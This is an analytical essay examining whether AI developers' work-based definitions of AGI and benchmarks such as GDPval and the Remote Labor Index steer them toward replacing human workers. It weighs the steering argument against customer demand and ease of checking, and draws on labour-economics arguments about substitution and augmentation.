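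Hendrycks and colleagues think Replacement AI could arrive before or after AGI. A less complete system could replace some workers first. For example, an AI that forgets everything overnight might still keep a company's accounts well by rereading its notes each morning. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them brittle and expensive, but an employer might accept them if the accounts were correct.

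An AI that reached 100 points would be closer to a worker than the paper's distinction suggests. Companies hire well-educated adults who lack specialized knowledge and train them. A system with full marks for storing new memories could learn a job in much the same way. One sample task for that ability, "Please format the Balance Sheet to match the new standard discussed this week", is an ordinary request to a junior accountant.

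The link between general intelligence and work also predates OpenAI. Burnell and colleagues trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, which described systems usable in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

A team working from a list of abilities would put effort into attention, social cognition and metacognition even where no customer was paying for them. Metacognition would be especially useful in a tool that assists people, because a radiologist can better judge when to overrule software that flags its likely errors. It would also make the software safer to run unsupervised.

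Neither list requires an AI to work unsupervised for weeks. A system that only answers questions could have every ability on both lists, and so meet an ability-based definition, but fail as a drop-in remote worker. Turning it into a worker would take practice on long projects and connections to a company's software, which would probably be much easier than building the abilities. A company with an ability-based goal can therefore postpone the decision about replacing workers, but it will end up with most of what it needs to replace them.

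Burnell and colleagues advise developers to test a system on the actual work it will do before deploying it. They expect those tests, rather than their cognitive tests, to help predict economic effects.

### Meta's personal superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people in virtually every area. In *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out a plan to give everyone a superintelligence that knows them deeply and helps with their own aims, such as creating things, having adventures and being a better friend. He contrasts this with unnamed others in the industry who, he writes, want to direct superintelligence centrally "towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on a dole. OpenAI's charter is the obvious comparison, though it mentions neither central direction nor a dole.

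A team that followed Zuckerberg's letter literally would build something unlike an office worker. He expects people to spend less time in productivity software and to use glasses that see and hear what they do as their main computers. The team's system would need to know about a user's friends, habits and hopes, but rarely about a company's purchasing rules. But helping people achieve their goals covers almost anything, so a personal superintelligence should also help a user who wants to run a business without hiring anyone.

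Meta still described its goal as personal superintelligence in May 2026, according to APH Networks' *Meta Lays Off 8,000 More Employees, Zuckerberg Focused on 'Delivering Personal Superintelligence'*. Its layoffs of about a tenth of the company are weak evidence that the goal has changed, because the Miami Herald reports that Meta made them to offset its spending on AI.

The tools Meta has been building are more informative. Zuckerberg wants every employee, and eventually every user, to have a personal agent, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Superintelligence*. He is developing one for himself that finds information without going through layers of management, which is work that managers and their assistants now do. In April 2026 Meta also began tracking employees' computer activity to help build its agents, according to a Reuters report cited by the Miami Herald. These records are good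 material for training an AI to do office work, but much less useful for training one to help people be better friends.

Zuckerberg's forecast has also become harder to reconcile with his letter, which presented replacing "large swaths of society" as the alternative to Meta's plan. The New York Times has reported that he expects AI to replace most people who work in technology, according to TheWrap's *Meta to Cut 10% of Staff as Company Centers AI Initiatives*, though he can expect this without wanting it.

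### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft's goal places more limits on the design. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes systems that mostly specialize in one field, have restricted autonomy and stay under human control. Suleyman does not want AI "designed to beat all humans at all tasks" and writes that it should "support and grow human roles, not take them away". In an interview with Semafor, he accepted that control would mean giving up maximum capability (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

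A team following this description could not build Amodei's "country of geniuses," which requires AI that is capable in most fields and can work independently for weeks. Specialization would also help displaced workers, because an AI that can only diagnose illness can't also do the job a displaced doctor takes next.

Suleyman's plan would not necessarily protect doctors' jobs. His main example is medical superintelligence, and he reports that a Microsoft system solved 85% of the notoriously difficult case challenges in the New England Journal of Medicine, while human doctors solved about 20% at best. He expects doctors to welcome the help, but a clinic could use the same system to employ fewer of them. The restriction on the system's autonomy would keep doctors in the work, but Suleyman does not say how strict it would be. He also concedes that developers of less safe systems may be able to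 move faster.

He sounded quite different three months later, in February 2026, when he told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that most of the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", which means by August 2027 at the latest. TechSpot reports that he also spoke of "professional-grade AGI", which Microsoft expects to win a large share of the business market.

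In the quoted remarks, Suleyman speaks only of tasks, although TechSpot describes his statement as a prediction that AI will replace most white-collar jobs. A lawyer whose drafting is automated might still have a larger role in advising clients. But AI that handles most tasks in law, accounting and marketing is hardly specialized, and fully automating those tasks leaves little room to restrict its autonomy. Microsoft could build a separate system for each profession, though together they would affect office workers much as one general system would.

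Suleyman has been more consistent about control. According to *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026), he argued in September 2026 that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control.

### Denials from OpenAI and Anthropic

Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wants to "augment and elevate" people, not build "entities to replace them", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*. He said "jobs doomerism" is probably wrong in the long term because people will find new and more fulfilling work. He added that those who don't want to work hard won't have to, and can still have an "amazing life of prosperity". Presumably AI would produce that prosperity, so his picture includes a good deal of automation as well as augmentation.

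OpenAI's plan of June 2026 rejects "entirely automating everything", but this rules out very little, because a company could automate 95% of everything without contradicting it. Altman and Pachocki also write in the plan that OpenAI builds systems to help people do more of what they choose and not to "replace human judgment about what matters". Engineers could design for that by making an agent explain the trade-offs in a decision and wait for an answer, whereas a fully independent agent would pick an option itself. But the statement covers people's role in making decisions, not their jobs, and many jobs consist mainly of carrying out other people's decisions.

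OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) comes closer to an alternative target. It reports that typical "power users" of ChatGPT use seven times as much computing as typical users and can therefore "produce more economically valuable work". The charter uses almost the same phrase for the work at which AI should outperform people, but here people do the work and AI makes them better at it. A developer who adopted this as a goal would compare a person using AI with the same person working alone, so an agent that worked without people would score nothing, however capable it was. However, OpenAI uses the figure to encourage people to use AI more and has not made it a definition of success.

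In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that "enduring job displacement is undesirable and dangerous" and that "we should do everything we can to minimize or prevent it". He says Anthropic helps its customers find new sources of revenue so that they can do more with their existing staff, and looks for ways to keep people active as AI improves. He admits that significant and lasting job loss may happen anyway, and may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI broadly replicates human thinking.

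Amodei's statement is more candid than Altman's post. If the danger comes from replicating human thinking broadly, a developer could reduce it by building something narrower, but Amodei doesn't propose this. His remedies come after the technology exists: better statistics, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job and, if necessary, long-term income support. Nothing in the statement would lead Anthropic's engineers to build a different model, though it might change the products they build around it and how they advise customers.

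Whether the companies behave as these statements suggest is a separate matter, which depends on what they sell and how their customers use it.

### A personal AGI and an AI worker

Altman and Pachocki list "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth as one of OpenAI's three main goals, along with an automated AI researcher and a faster-growing economy. The phrase resembles Zuckerberg's. For much paid work, a personal AGI is not very different from an AI employee, although the phrase suggests that it is.

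A bakery owner who pays a bookkeeper $200 a month could ask her personal AGI to do the accounts instead. It would read the invoices, match them to payments and prepare the tax return, exactly as an AI worker at an accounting firm would. If the bookkeeper has 40 such clients and 30 of them do the same, the bookkeeper's yearly income falls from

$$40 \times 200 \times 12 = \$96{,}000 \quad \text{to} \quad 10 \times 200 \times 12 = \$24{,}000.$$

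If thirty of a bookkeeper's customers start using AI to do their own books, and the bookkeeper loses three-quarters of their income, no employer has replaced anyone. A tax incentive for employers who avoid layoffs, one of Amodei's remedies, would not help if the bookkeeper is self-employed.

The main difference is who controls the system and who gains from it. The bakery owner keeps the $2,400 a year she used to pay, less the cost of the AI, whereas an accounting firm with an AI worker might keep most of the savings. This matters a great deal to the owner but not to the bookkeeper, who loses the work either way.

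Much of what people would ask a personal AGI to do is work they don't currently pay anyone for. Altman and Pachocki mention understanding a medical bill, learning a skill and caring for an aging parent. The bakery owner may never have paid a lawyer to read her lease, in which case an AI that reads it would not replace a lawyer's work.

An AI designed for these goals could differ most from an AI worker in how it supports learning. Zuckerberg writes of helping people become who they aspire to be, and Suleyman wants an AI companion that supports its user but will also push back. A team that took these goals seriously would check what users could do without the AI after a few months, and would sometimes have the system teach a bakery owner to read a balance sheet instead of reading it for her. The developer of an AI worker has no reason to do either. But the bakery owner may just want her taxes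 done at the end of a long day, and a company that sells subscriptions will be tempted to have the AI do them for her.

### Whether to drop AGI as the goal

In February 2025 Blili-Hamelin and colleagues proposed that researchers stop treating AGI as the field's main goal, however anyone defines it. They argue, in part, that the word creates an illusion of agreement. A dispute in September 2026 fits this claim. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", and the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus is an author of the Hendrycks definition, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes him for then arguing from a different list of requirements, taken from a bet.

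Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that vague goals lead to experiments that nobody can refute, and that talk of generality lets developers put off deciding what a tool is for. They criticize AGI research for ignoring people it will affect and experts whose work it claims to cover. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to let more people help choose them.

The best reply to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, which they discuss themselves, is that the field needs better definitions of AGI, not a different goal. They concede that Google DeepMind's levels avoid some of the problems, and the ability profiles that DeepMind proposed a year later avoid more of them. If Huang had said that Astra beats the median adult on nine faculties out of ten, Marcus could have disputed a particular number. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that a single goal would still crowd out others,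 and that the term "AGI" attracts hype however carefully researchers define it.

The reply is a good defense of measuring AGI but a weaker defense of pursuing it, since evaluators can track how close AI is to human abilities without anyone trying to make AI match them.

If the field must have one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". Meta and Microsoft already have goals of roughly this kind, yet their leaders have still forecast the automation of most work in their own industry or in the professions. The specific goals that the critics prefer would constrain developers more. A team trying to shorten the wait for a cancer diagnosis does not need to build a system that can also do accounts and write contracts. Its system could still put radiologists out of work, as iKang's scan-reading software did, but it would not automate the other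 jobs they might move to.

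## The argument from targets to replacement, beginning with tests and training

The claim that a work-based target commits a company to replacing workers may mean any of three things. The first is that replacing workers is part of what the target means. A runner who sets out to win a race has set out to make everyone else lose, even if she never thinks about them. The second is that pursuing the target leads the company toward replacing workers, even if it never decides to. A school that judges its teachers by exam results in math and reading tends to shorten music lessons, even if it has not decided to cut music. The third is that adopting the target obliges the company to replace workers, even if it later changes its mind. A homeowner who signs a contract for a new kitchen owes the builder money even if she later decides she liked the old one.

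The wording of OpenAI's charter does not commit the company to replacing people, because AI could outperform them at most work without anyone using it in their place. A goal also does not bind a company unless somebody can enforce it, and OpenAI was free to leave its definition of AGI out of the principles it published in April 2026. It is harder to rule out that the goal steers the company toward replacement, since that can happen without anyone intending it.

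### The steering argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A target of beating people at paid work decides what a developer tests and trains for.
2. AI that meets the target can substitute for people.
3. Employers will then use it that way, and developers cannot or will not prevent this.

If all three are true, a developer with such a target is on course to replace workers, whatever its leaders want. But premises 2 and 3 could be true without premise 1. AI would then still replace people, and companies could not prevent this by rewriting their goals, because the goals would not have caused it. Premise 1 is therefore the one to test first.

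The difficult word in Premise 1 is "decides". A developer might test its models on accounting because its charter mentions economically valuable work, or because accounting firms buy software. The premise is true only if the developer would have built something different with a different target.

### How a target becomes a trained system

To train a model toward a goal stated in a charter, engineers need tasks and a way to grade the results. Somebody chooses an occupation, and people who work in it write tasks from their own experience and include the files a colleague would need. The model attempts the tasks, and other professionals compare its work with a person's. This gives the developer a benchmark, a standard test that it can repeat with each new model.

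The failures then show what to train on. Suppose a model books ordinary invoices correctly but records a refund as a second purchase. The developer can pay accountants to write several hundred refund tasks, each with a correct answer or a marking scheme. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to high marks.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that AI companies measure what each new model does well and badly, and that customers report further problems after the launch. Developers can fix a weakness by "collecting tasks that embody the current gap" and training the next model on them. His example is early image generators that drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, which many people took for a permanent limit of the technology.

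Amodei adds that nearly every such weakness gets fixed quickly, often within months. This slightly overstates the speed. Language models have made up facts from the beginning, and although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does this far less than its predecessor, it still had a rate of 4.2% on the company's internal test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Amodei's description of the method is more reliable than his estimate of its speed, because his company uses the method.

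### GDPval

OpenAI's main attempt to turn "economically valuable work" into a test is GDPval, which it released in September 2025 and named after gross domestic product (GDP). Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total pay, leaving out any in which more than 40% of the tasks are physical. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

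Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published five per occupation. The tasks, such as writing a legal brief, making an engineering drawing or preparing a nursing care plan, take an expert seven hours on average.

GDPval specifies several things the charter's definition leaves open. AI has to beat experienced professionals rather than average adults, and an occupation's importance depends on its total wages in 2024.

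Experts in the same occupation graded the published tasks by ranking unlabeled pieces of work, spending more than an hour on each comparison. They could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, for example because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Pairs of experts agreed only 71% of the time, so a difference of a point or two between models means little.

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated 47.6% of its work at least as good as the human expert's. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham's review for the research group Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). The latest official score appears to be 84.9%, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported in April.

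These percentages are easy to misread because they count ties as successes. If a share $t$ of comparisons end in a tie, two equally good professionals would each score

$$t + \frac{1 - t}{2} = \frac{1 + t}{2}.$$

GPT-5.2 Pro tied with the experts 14% of the time, so if their work had been equally good, it would have won or tied 57% of the time. It won or tied 74% of the time, so it was already clearly better than the experts at these tasks.

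However, the tasks exclude physical work, work that requires talking to other people, and work that depends on private data or a company's own software. Registered nurses are on the list of occupations, but a model can do well on the nursing tasks by writing good care plans, without having to calm a frightened patient. Each task also supplies everything the model needs to know. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that a real lawyer might have to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief would help. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the tasks, the models did worse.

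The score has two other problems. A win rate does not show how bad the losses are, and an accountant who does better work than a colleague nine times out of ten but invents a bank balance the tenth time won't keep the job. Brand and Burnham also note that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write once the half-year is over.

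### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that clients paid for, collected mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. One was a 3D model and animations of a pair of earbuds, and another was an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain". On average, the projects took people 29 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 12 hours.

An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%, or about six of the 230 projects that the researchers keep private for testing. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 95 projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude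 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic reports about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

Some of the rise probably came from fairer testing. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had a one-hour limit and little of the software they needed, and that the researchers later gave them much more time and software. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even with those changes, so most of the progress since then must have come from better models and better software around them.

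The index also has a measure of how far AI lowers the price of the work. Imagine one project that costs $100 and another that costs $900. If an AI can do the small one acceptably for $5 and fails at the other, the automation rate is 50%, but a client who always picks the cheapest acceptable worker saves only

$$1 - \frac{5 + 900}{100 + 900} = 9.5\%.$$

This includes the price that the charter leaves out, and it treats the freelancer and the AI as alternatives from the start.

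Like GDPval, the index covers a narrower range of work than its name suggests. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and projects with delayed results, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, which ruled out much programming and left mainly design, video, audio and similar work. Freelance projects also do not include what an employee learns about a company over several years.

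Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on these benchmarks would not show that AI could do whole jobs. They expect workers to spend less time producing things and more time delegating to AI and checking its output, as programmers already do.

### Scoring a person who works with AI

None of the three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham review grades work that a person and an AI have done together. The three are GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, in which an AI does tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. When GDPval came out, OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said that the economic value of AI would come "as a complement to workers", according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). GDPval can't confirm that, since it compares the AI's work with that of an expert working alone.

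The closest it comes is an estimate of time and cost. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. In the simplest case, with one attempt, let $H$ be the hours the expert needs alone, $R$ the hours needed to review the model's work, and $w$ the chance that it is good enough. The expected time is

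$$T = R + (1 - w)H.$$

Take a seven-hour task and, for the sake of argument, one hour of review. With $w = 0.476$ the expert needs about 4.7 hours on average, and with $w = 0.849$ about 2.1. (OpenAI also says its models did the tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but that figure ignores the time people spend on instructions and checking.)

In this calculation, the expert benefits only when the AI does the entire task well. The calculation has no term for an AI that improves the expert's own work, for example by asking a good question or pointing out a mistake in a draft. A developer who wanted to reduce $T$ would therefore try to raise $w$, as would a developer trying to replace the expert.

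A test could score a worker and an AI together, as the Swedish mammography trial did with radiologists and their software. A version of GDPval could give half of its accountants an AI and have graders compare their work with that of the other half. This would cost more, because testing each new model would require a new group of accountants, whereas GDPval can reuse the same human work each time. The expense may be as good an explanation for testing AI alone as any wish to replace accountants.

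### Buying work to train on

Developers and researchers get their tasks by paying people who do the work. For the Remote Labor Index, freelancers sold samples of past projects for $15 to $200 each, with an average of $41. The original clients had paid far more, and Brand and Burnham wonder whether the price was enough to get careful descriptions. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from their present and past jobs to test its models against that work.

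For agents that work over many steps, developers need an imitation workplace as well as finished documents. This workplace, usually called an environment, has files, software and sometimes simulated colleagues. Surge AI, which sells training data and the services of experts, has published a set of environments for tax work. Its *DAYJOB* (2026) describes 50 environments with 1,789 files, in which records conflict and clients don't know what to ask.

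In one task, a woman named Anna wants to know whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly worked out that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. Any good accountant would also have mentioned that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027, but the agent did not.

DAYJOB is a benchmark, but the same kind of environment can also train a model. The only difference is whether the developer uses the score to adjust the model or just writes it down. Another supplier, Mercor, built APEX-Agents with its own network of experts. The best score on it was 30% in February 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. (Mercor has revised the test, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.)

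A supplier's benchmark shows what is for sale, but not what developers buy, though there are some signs of demand. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. OpenAI gave an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see if its GDPval score would rise, and it did. A year later, the company attributed Astra's skill at office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments".

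So developers test their models on paid work and train them for it, but it is less certain that they do so because of their definitions of AGI. The best direct evidence is that Tejal Patwardhan, first author on the GDPval paper, told Axios the test was "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI". Her remark shows that people at OpenAI connect the test with the target, but not that OpenAI would have skipped the test if it had defined AGI differently.

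### How expectations steer technology

Stated goals can probably steer an industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Chipmakers came to treat the forecast as a schedule. Their roadmaps listed the improvements each kind of equipment would need and by when, and suppliers worked toward those dates because they expected everyone else to.

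Sociologists have studied many such cases. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente (2006) argue that expectations about the future attract investment, justify projects and define people's roles. For example, an engineer who believes the field will have AI coworkers in two years has a reason to start building the permission system they will need.

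Measures can have a similar effect. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Espeland and Sauder describe how American law schools responded to a magazine's rankings by moving money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some schools also steered students with lower scores into part-time programs that the ranking did not count. Deans mostly disliked the rankings but could not safely ignore them. Aguilera Briones applies this line of research to AGI, arguing that whoever sets the working definition gains power over investment, regulation and research priorities.

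Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that AI researchers, too, chase top scores on popular benchmarks for money and reputation, even though a benchmark is often a poor guide to how a model will perform in real use. If they are right, a popular benchmark of paid work can influence developers who never adopted a work-based definition of AGI.

This research supports premise 1 only up to a point. Moore's forecast would not have guided anyone for long if customers had not wanted faster chips or if physics had not allowed them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves mention a case that needed no stated goal. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, revived in the 2010s partly because suitable hardware happened to be widely available.

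### Customers and work that is easy to check

The simplest rival explanation is that developers train AI to do paid work because people pay for it. A developer that defined AGI as the ability to write moving poetry would still have a financial reason to train AI to work on spreadsheets, because it would have salaries and computing bills to cover and banks spend more on spreadsheets than on poetry.

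OpenAI's research fits this explanation. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's economists found that weekly requests to its most advanced models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, and they linked benchmark gains to faster growth in use. If higher scores bring more business, even a company that cared only about revenue would want them.

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, neither of which is a frontier developer, created the Remote Labor Index. Dan Hendrycks, one of its senior authors, defines AGI by mental abilities, so his interest in testing AI on work evidently did not depend on defining AGI by work.

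Comparing developers does not settle whether Premise 1 is true. Google DeepMind defines AGI by cognitive tasks, and in April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3% on GDPval, well behind GPT-5.5's 84.9%. If Premise 1 is true, this gap is expected. But Gemini also trailed on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, with 16.7% against 35.4%, so it may have been a weaker model overall. And the first model to lead on GDPval came from Anthropic, which has never adopted OpenAI's definition, though its talk of virtual collaborators is close to it.

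The other rival explanation is that developers train for whatever they can check easily. A computer can test a program or check a mathematical answer millions of times a day. This gives every developer a reason to train for programming, whatever its goals. Ease of checking also helps explain which work the benchmarks leave out, since Mazeika and colleagues dropped projects that their evaluators could not easily inspect.

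Cheap marking can't explain why OpenAI built GDPval, though. OpenAI paid professionals to spend more than an hour on each comparison, and they still disagreed more than a quarter of the time. OpenAI wanted to know about this kind of work enough to accept a slow and noisy test.

The choice of occupations is more revealing. GDPval includes concierges, recreation workers and rental clerks, who are unlikely to be among OpenAI's most valuable customers. They are on the list because real estate and government make up a large part of GDP. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, consider this way of choosing a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, so their benchmark covers chip design, trading, law and similar work, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. (The best model scores only 12% on it.)

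A developer that followed its customers would have built something more like GDPx, so the target seems to have shaped GDPval. Yet the training material that suppliers advertise is for tax, banking, law and consulting, which are lucrative fields. The charter may have influenced what OpenAI measured, while customers had more influence on what it trained for. If so, premise 1 is partly true of testing and doubtful for training.

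### The missing score for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 did not include a GDPval score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) calls the omission odd, given how OpenAI defines AGI. GDPval was the OpenAI benchmark most relevant to Greg Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived.

One likely reason is that GDPval had stopped being useful. GPT-5.5 had scored less than two points higher than its predecessor, and expert graders disagreed so often that scores had little room to rise above 85%. OpenAI continued to test its models on work. The launch page lists scores for Astra of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where the previous model scored 18.1%. Agents' Last Exam tests long professional workflows in 55 fields, according to OpenAI's description as reposted by Tabbit.

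Still, if the charter's definition had determined what OpenAI measured, the company would have had strong reason, when it announced the AGI era, to show how much economically valuable work Astra could do. Instead, it relied mainly on Astra's skill with computers, which it was also selling.

Two months later, OpenAI introduced *LifeVal*, a benchmark that measures how well AI helps people with everyday tasks such as finding childcare, managing their finances and dealing with government paperwork. Most people do these things without pay, so the charter's definition would not obviously have led OpenAI to test them. Altman's newer goal of a personal AGI for everyone might have led the company to do so, as might the very large number of ChatGPT users who want help with childcare and paperwork.

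### What would separate the target from demand

Premise 1 makes a prediction that somebody with access to a developer's records could check. For each occupation $i$, let $s_i$ be its share of the developer's training tasks, $W_i$ the total pay of the people in it, $R_i$ the revenue the developer expects from it, and $V_i$ how cheaply one can check the work. Then estimate

$$s_i = a + bW_i + cR_i + dV_i.$$

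If the charter's target guides training, $b$ should be positive even after allowing for revenue and ease of checking. If customer demand guides it, $c$ should be large and $b$ close to zero. For example, shop supervisors are numerous, and their combined pay put them on GDPval's list, while chip designers are few but work for companies that will pay a lot for better AI. A developer with far more training tasks for chip designers than for shop supervisors is probably choosing tasks for revenue.

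A change of target while the customers stay the same would also be informative. OpenAI came close to this in April 2026, when Altman restated the company's principles without the charter's definition of AGI. OpenAI had published a GDPval score three days earlier but left the test out of its September launch, which fits the idea that the definition had mattered. But GDPval was nearly saturated by then, and the launch included other tests of professional work, which suggests that little had changed. A clearer sign would be a developer adopting augmentation as its goal and then starting to grade people working with its AI, even though its customers had not asked for it.

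The most direct evidence of whether the target shapes training would be the orders that training teams send to companies like Surge AI and Mercor, along with the reasons for them. A team might ask for 500 tasks in shop management because its tests cover too little of the economy, in which case the target is shaping training, or because a supermarket chain has threatened to cancel its contract, in which case the team is responding to a customer.

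## Whether AI that matches human work must substitute for it

Premise 2 of the steering argument is that AI which meets a work-based target can substitute for people. This seems true almost by definition if "substitute" means that an employer could use a machine instead of a person whose work it does better. In economics, however, a substitute lowers the demand for human labor, and many machines that outperform people at something have raised it.

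### Imitating people and doing what they cannot

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) distinguishes AI that imitates people from AI that does things people can't. When a machine can do a worker's job, the employer can choose between them, so the wage the worker can ask for falls as the machine gets cheaper. But a machine whose abilities no person has usually needs to work alongside people, and their time becomes more valuable. For example, jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much farther in an hour, and air travel grew so much as a result that airlines needed more pilots.

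The distinction between augmenting and replacing workers is hard to apply because one machine can do both. Another of Brynjolfsson's examples is the bulldozer, which makes its driver worth far more than a worker with a shovel. It also does the work of many people with shovels, so it can replace the rest of the crew.

Brynjolfsson also thinks imitating human work is a poor goal even for someone who cares only about wealth. Suppose Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job his neighbors did. The Greeks would not have had to work and would have had all the clay pots and tunics they wanted, but the machines would still have treated the sick by bloodletting. People today are better off mainly because of goods and services that nobody had then.

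By this test, most work-based targets count as imitation, since they define success by work that people already do. Amodei's "country of geniuses" fits that description least, because it should be able to prove theorems no human has proved.

In 2022 Brynjolfsson did not think full substitution was close. He and two colleagues had examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. But they published that analysis in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out, so it is weak evidence of what current AI can do.

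### Tools that need an expert

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, quote the charter's definition of AGI to explain why workers are understandably pessimistic about AI. They sort technologies into five kinds:

- **Labor-augmenting:** an electric cable stripper makes electricians faster at what they already do.
- **Capital-augmenting:** a lighter, faster cable stripper improves a machine they already use.
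- **Automating:** a robot installs the cables itself.
- **Expertise-leveling:** a device that clips onto a finger lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen, which used to take a blood sample, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse.
- **New task-creating:** fiber optics create work that needs expertise nobody had before.

They think only the last kind is certain to be good for workers. A better cable stripper can help or hurt electricians, who earn less if the price of an installation falls faster than the number of installations rises.

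Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn about $79,000 a year in the United States. The first gives step-by-step instructions to people with no training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults. The third teaches them to maintain spacecraft, a job that few people have yet. The first tool would lower mechanics' pay even if airlines hired more of them, because their training would no longer be scarce.

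They also argue that AI is better suited to assistance than automation. A stethoscope misses a lot but is still useful because a doctor interprets what it picks up. A system that works alone has nobody to catch its mistakes, so they think it must be almost flawless. That standard is too high, since employers already accept mistakes from human staff and only need the machine to make fewer or cheaper ones. The argument also gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable.

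More important for premise 2, they concede that a tool that let anyone do anything without expertise, judgment or training would "fully commodify labor". AI that met the most ambitious targets would be roughly that tool. Their paper gives developers good reasons to build something else, but it does not show that workers' skills would stay valuable if AI met those targets.

### A job of ten tasks

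Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and AI learns to do some of them at almost no cost. When AI does five, the worker can spend twice as long on the other five and produce twice as much. When AI does nine, the worker does only the tenth task and produces ten times as much. If AI does a share $s$ of the tasks and customers want $D$ times as much output as before, the number of jobs changes by a factor of

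$$D(1 - s).$$

If AI does nine of the ten tasks, a tenfold increase in demand would preserve the jobs, but if it does all ten, the share of work left for people, $1 - s$, is zero, and no jobs remain however much demand grows.

Whether demand would grow tenfold depends on how customers respond to lower prices. If wages were the only cost and competition passed on the whole saving, the price would fall by 90%. Economists measure the response with an elasticity, $\varepsilon$. In the simplest case, cutting the price to a tenth multiplies sales by $10^{\varepsilon}$, so the number of jobs changes by a factor of

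$$\frac{10^{\varepsilon}}{10} = 10^{\varepsilon - 1}.$$

At an elasticity of 1, employment doesn't change. At 0.5, sales roughly triple and 68% of the jobs disappear. At 1.5, sales grow about 32-fold and the number of jobs triples. Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that economists don't have the data to say what these elasticities are.

As the example shows, "most" and "all" are very different targets. If AI does 60% of the tasks in every job, each worker produces 2.5 times as much, and demand may well grow to match. If it does every task in 60% of jobs, those jobs disappear. The charter's definition fits both cases. One report worded OpenAI's definition as all economically valuable work, which fits only if AI can do every job from end to end.

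When the elasticity is above 1, employment in an occupation keeps growing as AI takes over more of its tasks, until AI learns the last one and employment falls to zero. Growing employment is therefore weak evidence that an occupation is safe.

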